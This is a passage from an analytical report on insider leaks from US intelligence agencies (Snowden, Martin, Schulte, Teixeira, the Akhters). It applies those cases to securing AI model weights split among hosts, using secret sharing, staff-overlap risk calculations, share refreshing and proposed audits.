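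The thief probably did not take a folder called Gold, which held the final versions of all the tools and was better protected than the rest of the network. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a test of compartments, since the same thief on the same network seems to have taken only the less protected material. But Gold was also several terabytes in size, and he may have left it because it would have taken too long to copy.

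The task force also found that the CIA had failed to coordinate its response to warning signs. The medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and line managers had sometimes not combined what each of them knew. Officials redacted most of the details, so it is unclear which warnings concerned Schulte, but his managers did know that he had misused his administrator rights that month.

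Schulte was convicted in three separate trials. In March 2020 a jury found him guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. In July 2022 a second jury convicted him on eight counts for stealing and passing on the CIA's files and for trying to release more secrets from jail. A third convicted him in September 2023 of crimes involving images of child sexual abuse. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, this was the longest sentence so far for disclosing defense secrets outside traditional spying. The 40 years cover the crimes from all three trials, so the sentence is not directly comparable with Martin's nine years.

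### Jack Teixeira's support job

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained classified workstations for an intelligence unit, which required an account on JWICS, the top secret network from which Snowden had also copied documents. The Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force explained in *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) that technicians need access to such a system but not to the intelligence on it. But some people in the unit believed that anyone with a clearance and an account could read whatever they found. The unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. At night Teixeira's three-person crew was often alone in the building, and nobody controlled what they printed. From early 2022 he posted secrets on Discord, a chat platform,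 to impress his online friends, according to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty to six counts.

People in the unit noticed Teixeira's behavior four times. In the summer of 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence, and in September someone saw him copying it onto a note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he shredded it. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again, after two orders to stop. The Inspector General found that three people deliberately did not report his behavior in full, though they knew they had to. Some members of the unit had feared that security officials would "overreact".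 The officials eventually received a much milder version and did not investigate. The Pentagon's background investigators had also found some negative information about him, but the unit learned only that he had been cleared. A full report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people, according to *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*, a report by CBS News.

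### The cases side by side

The last row of the table is partly a matter of judgment, because most of these organizations lacked more than one control that might have helped.

| | Snowden | Martin | Schulte | Teixeira | Akhter brothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Dell, then Booz Allen | Seven contractors | CIA | Air National Guard | Opexus |
| Role | Administrator, then analyst | Probably a computer security specialist | Developer and temporary administrator | Computer support technician | Software engineers |
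| Separate systems reached | Two networks with several agencies' documents | Unknown; had documents from four agencies | One network | Several, including JWICS | Many agencies' databases, about 96 of them deleted |
| At once or over time | At once | Mostly over time | One system only | At once | At once |
| How access was gained | Job, administrator rights, at least one colleague's certificate | Jobs; details not public | Administrator session left open | Maintenance account | Job; one account left open after dismissal |
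| Time before discovery | About 11 months | Up to 20 years | Over 10 months | About 14 months | Days at most for the deletions, longer for the copying |
| Who discovered it | The press | Kaspersky Lab | WikiLeaks announced it | The press | Not public for the deletions; Mandiant for the copied files |
| Main missing control | Second person for removable media | Checks on material leaving buildings | Monitoring, and closing open sessions | Review of searches and printing | Closing both accounts before the dismissal |

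### What recurs

All five cases involve people with technical jobs, and in the four where the method is known, the job supplied most of the access. Schulte came closest to breaking in, but he used an administrator session that he had been entitled to open. Snowden and Teixeira mostly read what any cleared person with an account could have read. Snowden's technical job gave him a way to take files off the network, and Teixeira's gave him his account.

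Insiders seem to take what is within their reach. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the Defense Department. In the 23 cases where the person's clearance could be compared with the level of the stolen material, the material was never above the clearance. Clearance levels may have stopped some people from taking more, but they could not stop anyone from taking secrets at or below their own level that they had no need to know.

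Monitoring was weak in every case, but in different ways. The CIA did not monitor users on the network where Schulte worked. NSA had alerts, but Snowden's copying looked like part of his job. Records of Teixeira's searches existed, but apparently nobody looked at them in time. An FBI agent's declaration, filed with the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), describes an audit that found hundreds of his searches on a classified system, going back to 26 February 2022. The agent watched the audit on 17 April 2023, four days after the arrest.

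Teixeira should have been much easier to catch than Snowden. A technician who repairs workstations has no reason to search for intelligence about the war in Ukraine, and simply comparing his searches with his job title might have flagged him.

Outsiders revealed the loss in every case except Opexus, where the damage was obvious at once. An agency that learns of a theft from a newspaper or a Russian security company has no reason to think it would have learned of one that outsiders didn't notice.

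In most of the cases, someone had a warning that did not reach the people who needed it. The CIA's doubts about Snowden did not reach NSA in 2009. Teixeira's squadron kept most of what it knew from security officials. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the FDIC did warn Opexus about the Akhters, but there is no sign that Opexus's other customers received the warning while the brothers still had access. The CIA's offices failed to combine what they knew about insiders in general, but the more obvious failure in Schulte's case was that managers acted on a warning but left a session open. There was no known warning about Martin.

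### What does not recur

The motives have little in common. Snowden said he wanted to expose mass surveillance, and Martin was probably a hoarder. Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA for the way it had responded to his security breaches, and Teixeira wanted to impress his friends. Muneeb Akhter deleted databases within minutes of losing his job, but he had already been collecting other people's passwords, which he later used for his own benefit.

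Jaros and colleagues found at least one motive for 79 of their 83 people. They identified money as a motive for 40, ideology for 25, and revenge and career ambitions for 13 each. Many people had more than one motive. Nobody in the table above is known to have sold secrets to a foreign government, although that is what security officers have traditionally feared most.

The cases also do not share a formal administrator role. Snowden had one, Schulte had one for a while, and Martin may never have had one. The Akhters had administrative access to databases. Teixeira's job was to maintain other people's workstations, and nothing in the public accounts suggests he used special rights to read the documents he leaked. A control that applied only to people with "administrator" in their job title would have missed at least two of the five cases (Teixeira and the Akhters) and probably a third (Martin).

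Contractor status made less difference than the best-known cases suggest. Schulte and Teixeira both worked for the government, and the CIA and the Air Force each lost track of a warning with no contractor involved. The CIA's failure was between offices of one agency, and the people who kept quiet about Teixeira worked in the same squadron.

Snowden and Martin both worked for Booz Allen, but this is weak evidence against the company because it employed so many intelligence contractors. The Nation's *A New Spy Scandal Exposes the Corruption of Privatized Intelligence* put Booz Allen's cleared intelligence staff at 12,000, almost 27 percent of the 45,000 contractors then working for the intelligence agencies. Snowden had also done most of his copying while at Dell.

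Contractor status probably does affect how many organizations one insider can harm. Schulte, an employee, reached one agency's network. Martin had seven employers in 23 years and collected papers as he went, while the Akhters served many agencies from one job. Government employees can do either, but contractors do so routinely because their employers make money by moving them between customers or having them serve several at once. Teixeira is a partial exception. He was not a contractor, but he could read several agencies' reports, though only because the agencies had put them on a shared network.

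### How the choice of cases shapes the pattern

These cases are famous because the losses were large, and that alone would explain some of what they have in common. Someone who can open only a few files cannot cause one of the largest leaks in history, however disloyal they are. The people behind the largest leaks will therefore mostly have had broad access, even if such people are no more likely than anyone else to steal.

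Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence service has 10,000 administrators and 200,000 ordinary users, and that one person in 10,000 in each group steals secrets over a decade, which makes one administrator and twenty ordinary users. If the administrator takes a million documents and the others take a few dozen each, the administrator's case will be the best known. Both groups steal at the same rate, but a reader of the news might conclude that administrators are less loyal.

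The cases can show how much damage an administrator can do, but not how likely an administrator is to do it. Calculating the real rate would require a count of all comparable administrators, including those who did nothing wrong, and no public source gives one. ODNI does not report how many cleared people have privileged access, and NSA could not document its own numbers for 2013.

Weak monitoring is also common in these cases partly because of how they were selected. If an agency stops an administrator after the first fifty files, the case is small and may never become public. The large cases are mostly those in which monitoring failed, so they are not evidence of how often it works.

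The known cases are also biased toward leaks that are easy to discover. Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all gave their material to someone who published it, which made the loss obvious. A person who quietly sells secrets, or keeps them at home as Martin did, may go unnoticed for much longer. In the 79 cases where Jaros and colleagues could measure the time from the first theft to arrest, 32 lasted two years or less and 11 lasted more than ten. These cases include only people who were caught, so the true share of long cases may be higher.

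Warning signs are easier to find in hindsight. After a disaster, investigators interview everyone and find the rude e-mail, the strange question or the bad performance review. They do not investigate the thousands of other employees who behaved the same way and stole nothing. Jaros and colleagues found that somebody had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in 32 of their 83 cases, or 39 percent. That is much less than the famous cases suggest, although the public sources they used may have left out some warnings. Somebody reported the behavior in 23 of the 32 cases, so the silence in Teixeira's squadron may be unusual.

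The same study found that a setback at work, such as a demotion or a lost clearance, contributed to the decision in 20 cases. Schulte's transfer and the Akhters' dismissal fit this pattern. But far more people are demoted or dismissed than steal secrets, so a setback is a poor predictor of theft and is more useful as a prompt to check that the person's access has actually ended.

### Contractors and employees in larger studies

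The best long-run figures come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office that also produced the study by Jaros and colleagues. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) examined 209 Americans who had committed offenses related to espionage, including leaks and some illegal exports, and grouped them by when they started.

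| Job at the time | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Civil servant | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Government contractor | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Job unrelated to espionage | 16% | 20% | 30% |

The contractors' share almost doubled after 1990, while the civil servants' share stayed the same. Herbig thought this was probably because the government hired many more contractors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and gave them more of the clearances. If so, contractors had become more common among offenders mainly because they had become more common at work. (Her summary describes three-quarters of the latest group as civil servants, but the detailed figures make clear that this means all civilians.)

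A rough comparison with the number of clearances supports her explanation. In the latest group, 45 people were in the military, the civil service or government contracting, and 14 of them (31 percent) were contractors. In ODNI's 2019 count, contractors were 24 percent of everyone eligible for classified information, 32 percent of those who had access and 36 percent of those eligible at the top secret level. Relative to their numbers, contractors therefore seem to have offended about as often as government staff.

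This comparison is crude. With only 14 contractors, chance could have moved their share up or down by ten percentage points or more. Contractors probably held a smaller share of clearances for much of the period from 1990 to 2015, when the offenses began, and accounting for that would make their record look worse. Some of the offenders also had no clearance. The figures cast doubt on a large difference between contractors and employees, but there could easily be a modest one.

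The 83 Defense Department cases look slightly better for contractors. When they began stealing, 44 of the people were in the military, 18 were federal employees and 12 were federal contractors, about 16 percent of the three groups combined. But the study covers arrests from late 1985 onwards, and many of the people had begun stealing when contractors did less of the work. The two PERSEREC studies also cover some of the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

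None of the insiders in the comparison table could have been among those 83, because the study required a conviction by the end of 2017. Snowden has never stood trial, and Martin, Schulte, Teixeira and the Akhters pleaded guilty or went to trial on these charges after that date. Studies of this kind depend on public reports and can repeat their mistakes. In their introduction, Jaros and colleagues wrote that Martin had allegedly stolen 50 terabytes of data, but that was the prosecutors' estimate of everything on his devices.

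Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division collects insider incidents from business and government, covering fraud, sabotage, misuse and the theft of intellectual property. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), 20 percent of the insiders were "trusted business partners", a category that includes contractors, consultants and the staff of partner firms. Another 73 percent were not, and the status of the rest was unknown. The institute warned that its figures exclude undetected insiders. They also omit the number of partners and employees who had access, so readers cannot calculate a rate for either group.

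There is even less evidence on privileged users. An older CERT article looked at 15 insiders, out of more than 200 cases on file, who had used programming techniques in their attacks. Five of the 15 were system administrators, two of them contractors. But people who attack with programs are bound to be more technical than other insiders, and five administrators are far too few to compare contractors with employees. None of these studies compares how often privileged and ordinary users steal.

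The CERT collection is more useful for showing how contracting can create an opening that ordinary employment does not. In one case, a firm that supplied computer support to a government agency dismissed a system administrator on a Friday without telling the agency, and the administrator's remote access still worked. Over the weekend, the administrator used an unauthorized account, created earlier, to disable the agency's server, change passwords and clear the error logs. The agency's systems were down for 12 hours. In another case, an employer barred a contractor from its own building after a dispute, but the contractor could still enter the energy facility where they worked. The contractor went there and cut the power to computers that controlled the exchange of electricity between power grids.

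## What the cases predict for engineers who serve several hosts

The insider studies do not show how often people with privileged access steal, so nobody can calculate the chance that an engineer will take an AI model's weights. But it is possible to compare ways of staffing the hosts. If every engineer is equally likely to steal, the risk depends mainly on how many hosts each one can reach.

### The smallest group that can rebuild the weights

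Suppose a developer splits a model's weights into n shares, any t of which can rebuild the weights, and gives one share to each of n hosts. An auditor lists every engineer and writes beside each name the hosts whose shares that engineer could copy. The strength of the split depends on the smallest number of engineers who could together copy shares from t hosts.

With three hosts and a threshold of three, three people must collude if the hosts have entirely separate staffs. If one engineer serves hosts A and B, she needs only a partner at C, so two people are enough. If she serves all three hosts, she can act alone, however many honest people work beside her. In general, a threshold of t hosts requires t people to collude when the staffs are separate, but only one person if anyone can reach t hosts alone.

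Computer scientists study this problem as separation of duty, the principle that a sensitive task should need more than one person. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri express it as a rule that no k − 1 users may together hold all the permissions for a task, and prove that checking this rule is intractable in general but easy when k is small. When k is 2, an auditor can make sure that no single engineer can rebuild the weights by checking each engineer's permissions once.

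Making the list is harder because it would have to combine the records of several competing companies, and in 2013 NSA did not know how many people had privileged access even to its own systems. The list would also have to include what each engineer could do in practice. Snowden's entry, for example, should have included whatever he could open with a colleague's certificate.

The developer's own staff also belong on the list, because the developer had the complete weights before splitting them. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A thief who copied such a laptop could get the weights without access to any of the hosts.

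### Three hosts with ten engineers each

Suppose that three hosts have ten engineers each and that rebuilding the weights takes all three shares. Each engineer has an illustrative 0.1 percent chance per year of becoming compromised, meaning that she steals the shares she can reach or lets somebody else steal them. Suppose also that engineers become compromised independently of one another.

If each host has a separate staff of ten engineers, and each engineer has a 0.001 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that a host has at least one compromised engineer that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996. A thief needs a compromised engineer at all three hosts, and the chance of that is 0.00996³, or about one in a million.

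Now suppose that one engineer serves all three hosts and each host has nine other engineers of its own, for a total of 28. The shared engineer has a 0.001 chance of becoming compromised, which would give a thief access to all three hosts. If she stays honest, the thief needs a compromised engineer among the nine at every host, which has a chance of about 0.0000007. The total chance is about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the shared engineer.

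If the same ten engineers serve all three hosts, any one of them can steal the complete weights. If each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about one in a hundred. The risk would be the same if a single host with ten engineers held the complete weights, so splitting them across hosts gives no protection against insiders.

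The table adds the case of an engineer who serves two of the hosts, and shows what happens if any two shares are enough.

| Staffing | Yearly chance of theft, all three shares needed | Yearly chance of theft, any two shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staffs of ten | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| One engineer serves two hosts | 1 in 93,000 | 1 in 800 |
| One engineer serves all three hosts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 |
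| The same ten serve all three hosts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With separate staffs, lowering the threshold from three to two makes theft about 300 times as likely, because a thief can succeed with any of three pairs of hosts. It also lets the developer lose one host without losing the weights. But an engineer who serves two hosts becomes just as dangerous as one who serves all three, so a developer who chooses the lower threshold should worry about staff overlap between any two hosts.

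These figures also show that the number of authorized people can be a poor measure of risk. If three hosts replace their thirty separate engineers with one shared team of ten, they cut that number by two-thirds but, with a threshold of three, make theft about 10,000 times as likely. If each host instead cuts its own staff to three, the chance of theft falls to about one in 37 million. NSA's promised 90 percent cut in administrators could have made theft either more or less likely.

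### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. Even if each of a plant's three pumps rarely fails, the plant seems much less safe when one maintenance crew can make the same mistake on all three. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes such events as multiple failures with a shared cause, which can undo the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry has had guidance on them since 1975. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, says analysts look for groups of components that share, for example, a manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

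A simple model of this uses β (beta), the fraction of a component's failures that affect all the components at once. If each component fails with probability q, the chance of losing them all is at least βq. In the example above, q is about 0.01. When one of each host's ten engineers serves all three hosts, β is about 0.1, so βq is one in a thousand. When all ten do, β is 1 and βq is one in a hundred. Both figures match the longer calculation.

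Adding a fourth host and requiring its share as well would make theft about a hundred times less likely if that host had its own staff, but would make almost no difference if the shared engineer also served it.

The figure of one in a million is probably too optimistic even for separate staffs, because almost any common cause would outweigh it. Suppose a single event, such as a theft of personnel records that a spy then uses for blackmail, has a one in 100,000 chance each year of compromising somebody at every host. That risk is ten times the calculated one. Staff at different hosts may also know each other. If the Akhter twins had worked at two different hosts, an auditor would have counted them as two separate people, although they had already committed crimes together.

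People also differ from pumps because an attacker may choose which person to target. A spy who learns that one engineer serves three hosts has an obvious reason to approach her, so she is probably more likely than her colleagues to be compromised.

### Access at once and access over time

Muneeb Akhter could reach many agencies' databases from one laptop. An engineer with similar access to t hosts can rebuild the weights in an afternoon. Changing the shares more often does not help, because she can copy the new ones too. The only remedies are to remove some of her access or prevent her from using it alone.

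Martin's career suggests a slower method. An engineer who works for several hosts in turn can keep a copy of each one's share, although a list of current access never shows her at more than one host. If the shares have not changed, she can rebuild the weights once she has enough of them.

Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in office software. A clerk named Bob, who has permission to order goods, places an order. His employer then replaces that permission with permission to authorize payments, so Bob can authorize payment for his own order even though he never held both permissions at once. One solution is to keep a history of who did what. For the hosts, this would mean checking where each engineer has worked since the developer made the current shares.

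A long wait helps a thief even if nobody changes jobs. With separate staffs and shares that stay the same for ten years, each host has about a 9.5 percent chance of having at least one compromised engineer over the decade, and the chance that all three do is about one in 1,200. If shares from different years could not be combined, the thief would need all three hosts in the same year, and the chance over the decade would fall to about one in 100,000. The lower figure assumes that each compromise lasts only a year. An engineer who stays in her job and keeps stealing would get the new shares too.

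### Refreshing the shares

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how to make old shares useless without changing the secret. The hosts periodically work out new shares together and erase the old ones. In the paper's example, a secret has to last five years and the hosts refresh its shares weekly, so an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough hosts. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) considers an attacker who may eventually control every holder of a share, but only a limited number in any one period. Someone who moves from host to host as Martin moved between jobs is an attacker of this kind.

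Suppose the secret is 12 and any two of three shares can rebuild it. The developer picks a random number, say 5, and gives each host 12 plus 5 times the host's number, so hosts 1, 2 and 3 get 17, 22 and 27. Anyone with the first two shares can see that they rise by 5 per host, and can subtract 5 from 17 to get the secret, 12.

To refresh the shares, each host picks its own random number, multiplies it by each host's number, and sends out the results. Each host then adds the amounts it receives, and the amount it calculated for itself, to its old share.

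| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| From host 1, which picked 1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| From host 2, which picked 4 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
| From host 3, which picked −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| New share | 20 | 28 | 36 |

The new shares rise by 8 per host, and going back one step from 20 gives 12 again. The secret has not changed, and nobody had to rebuild it during the refresh. But an engineer who kept the old share from host 1 and then copied the new one from host 2 has 17 and 28. They differ by 11, so she calculates 6, which is wrong. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing.)

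If an attacker controls a host during a refresh, Herzberg and colleagues count that host as compromised in the periods before and after. Their full protocol also assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half the hosts in any period. With three hosts, the attacker can control at most one, which suits a threshold of two but not three. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, later studied refreshing shares when most of the holders may be dishonest.

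The hosts must also erase the old shares, including the copies in their backups. Schulte took the CIA's tools from backups. Similarly, an engineer who found last January's backups at two hosts could combine the old shares in them, even if the hosts had refreshed their shares many times since.

Refreshing shares of the weights themselves would also be cumbersome. In this kind of sharing, each share is as large as the secret, and every refresh requires each host to send a message of that size to each of the others. For a one-terabyte model and three hosts, that is six terabytes per refresh. It is much more efficient to encrypt the weights and split only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

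None of this works if the hosts run the model together and each holds some of its layers in usable form. The layers do not change from week to week, so an engineer could copy half of them from one host this year and the rest from another next year. Her old copies would lose their value only when the developer replaced the model.

### Insiders in plans for securing weights

The best-known scheme for protecting AI model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. RAND based the levels largely on interviews with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

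| Level | Attackers | Selected measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff have only the access they need |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Logs of sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Tests of employees' integrity, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
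| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A host that meets only level 2 therefore has no planned defense against the engineers in the worked example. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number aggressively, for instance to the "low tens", while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

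When weights are split among hosts, it matters just as much whether the same engineers serve more than one host. It also matters for RAND's independent layers, because two layers are not independent if one engineer administers both. RAND's summary of the levels describes what one organization should do and includes no rule about engineers who also work for another.

RAND came closer to such a rule in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report on protecting research ideas. For the top level, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend that nobody work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and that the compartments buy their supplies through separate channels. For level 4, they argue that no single insider should be able to get a complete set of a company's ideas. They expect the ban on shared staff to be particularly hard for AI researchers,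 who often need to combine ideas from several areas. A technician who replaces disks doesn't need to combine ideas, so the ban should be easier to apply to hosts.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, has drafted a detailed standard for the top level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. They would require two authorized people in the areas that hold the weights at all times, and an escort for every vendor. But they are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

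Two-person access helps even when hosts share staff. In the worked example, if the same ten engineers serve all three hosts but any theft requires two of them, the yearly chance of a theft falls from one in 100 to about one in 22,000. This estimate again assumes that engineers become compromised independently, and that the second person understands what the first is doing, which was doubtful for Microsoft's escorts.

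Thiergart and colleagues also repeat advice from a federal security catalog to rotate the people who approve sensitive actions, so that the same two do not collude in a theft. Rotating them within one host achieves this without creating any overlap between hosts. But if a contractor rotates its staff between hosts, each of them ends up having served several, as Martin did.

The draft does almost the opposite of splitting the weights. It keeps them in sealed areas, each within a single building, and physically limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training a model across distant sites infeasible. A developer who followed the draft would probably not spread a running model over several hosts, but could still split an encrypted backup or its key.

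*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes clearance-like systems inside AI companies and more government intelligence on how foreign states target their employees. This would make each engineer safer, but if hosts began to accept each other's clearances, one engineer could more easily serve several of them. Reciprocity between government agencies has the same effect.

Federal standards are at an early stage, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a first public draft. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft lists insiders and training a model at several data centers as separate threats. In the summary, the danger of using several sites comes from attacks on the network between them, not from staff who can enter more than one.

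### Objections to the comparison

**Model weights are much larger than documents, which makes copying them easier to notice.** RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models took up terabytes and would grow. But people have moved that much data before. Agents seized devices from Martin that held at least 50 terabytes, and the CIA could not rule out that Schulte had taken 34 terabytes. A two-terabyte model would take less than five hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection.

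If outgoing data were strictly limited to 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy would take almost eight months. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work without harming legitimate use. The limits do not stop a technician who carries out a disk. They also do not protect a share of an encryption key, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper, although the thief would still need the encrypted weights.

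**The engineer may be able to reach only encrypted machines.** This is the best objection where hosts only store shares of the weights. An engineer who can copy only data she cannot decrypt should not count as reaching that host. But somebody has to manage the keys, and an administrator at the developer who holds the keys for every host may be able to rebuild the weights with very little help. In that case, encryption protects against the hosts' staff but makes security depend more on the developer's staff.

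Encryption protects less when the hosts run the model. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that hardware that keeps data encrypted during use would be a major improvement. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial AI chips still fall short, and that the makers' security plans exclude physical attacks, such as those a repair technician might carry out.

Monitoring has improved in some places since Snowden. The Pentagon now requires cloud companies to record escorted engineers' commands, for example, and computers continuously check the records of people with clearances. But NSA's inspector general was still finding old faults years later, and Opexus failed to close a dismissed engineer's account in 2025. Each host also sees only its own systems. If an engineer makes one unusual copy at each of three companies that do not share their findings, each company may see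 only a slightly odd event.

Better monitoring also reduces the risk much more when hosts have separate staffs than when they share an engineer. Suppose it cuts each engineer's yearly chance of a successful theft from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. With separate staffs and a threshold of three, the chance of losing the weights falls a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion. With one engineer common to all three hosts, it falls only tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. As monitoring improves, the shared engineer accounts for more of the remaining risk.

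**A state could recruit someone at every host.** With $1 billion to spend, it could try to bribe existing staff or get its own people hired. Separate staffs make this harder, but by much less than the worked example suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the engineers a spy approaches agree to help, a fifth report him, and the rest refuse and keep quiet. If he keeps approaching engineers at a host until one agrees or reports him, he has a 71 percent chance of recruiting one there before anyone reports him, and a 36 percent chance of doing so at all three of three hosts.

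Halving a spy's chance of success is worthwhile, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold difference in the worked example. Splitting weights among separate staffs is therefore mainly a defense against people like Martin, Schulte and the Akhters, who were not working for a state as far as anyone knows. It would delay a determined government somewhat and give defenders some extra chances to catch the spy.

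### Predictions that hosts could check

The clearest prediction comes from NSA's experience. If hosts remove everyone's access to the servers that hold model weights and make people reapply, the access lists will shrink at first. They should start growing again within a year and be longer still after two, even if the hosts add no servers. A list that stayed flat for two years would count against this prediction. To test it, hosts would have to record how many people had access before and after the purge, which NSA did not do reliably.

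An auditor whom all the hosts trusted could compare their account lists and building entry records to find people who work for more than one host. If the earlier reasoning about the labor market is right, overlap will be greatest among escorts and technicians who replace parts, especially at data centers near each other. Administrators who specialize in one company's cloud should overlap much less. If the auditor found no overlap in any group, the danger in this model would be mostly theoretical for those hosts.

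Stricter vetting should increase the share of engineers with access to two or more companies' systems while investigators work through the new cases, and the share should then fall as more people pass. The Pentagon's June 2026 rules offer a test of this prediction, because they seem to require more cloud workers to pass a fuller investigation. If the share does not rise under those rules, cleared technicians are probably less scarce than the prediction assumes.

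The auditor will probably also find that at least a few engineers who have moved from one host to another still have a working badge, account or laptop from the old one. Snowden could still use his old desk after changing employers, and Muneeb Akhter's account was still open after his job ended. This prediction is safe for a large group, but a group of ten might have no such case.

The most direct test would use dummy shares, which are worthless files that look like real shares. Two hosts would each store one, and an engineer who serves both would follow the auditor's instructions to try to copy them a week apart. The cases suggest that she would get both files and that neither host would connect the two events. If a host stops her from copying the first file, its monitoring is better than that of any organization in these cases, and sharing an engineer is less dangerous there than the calculations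 imply.
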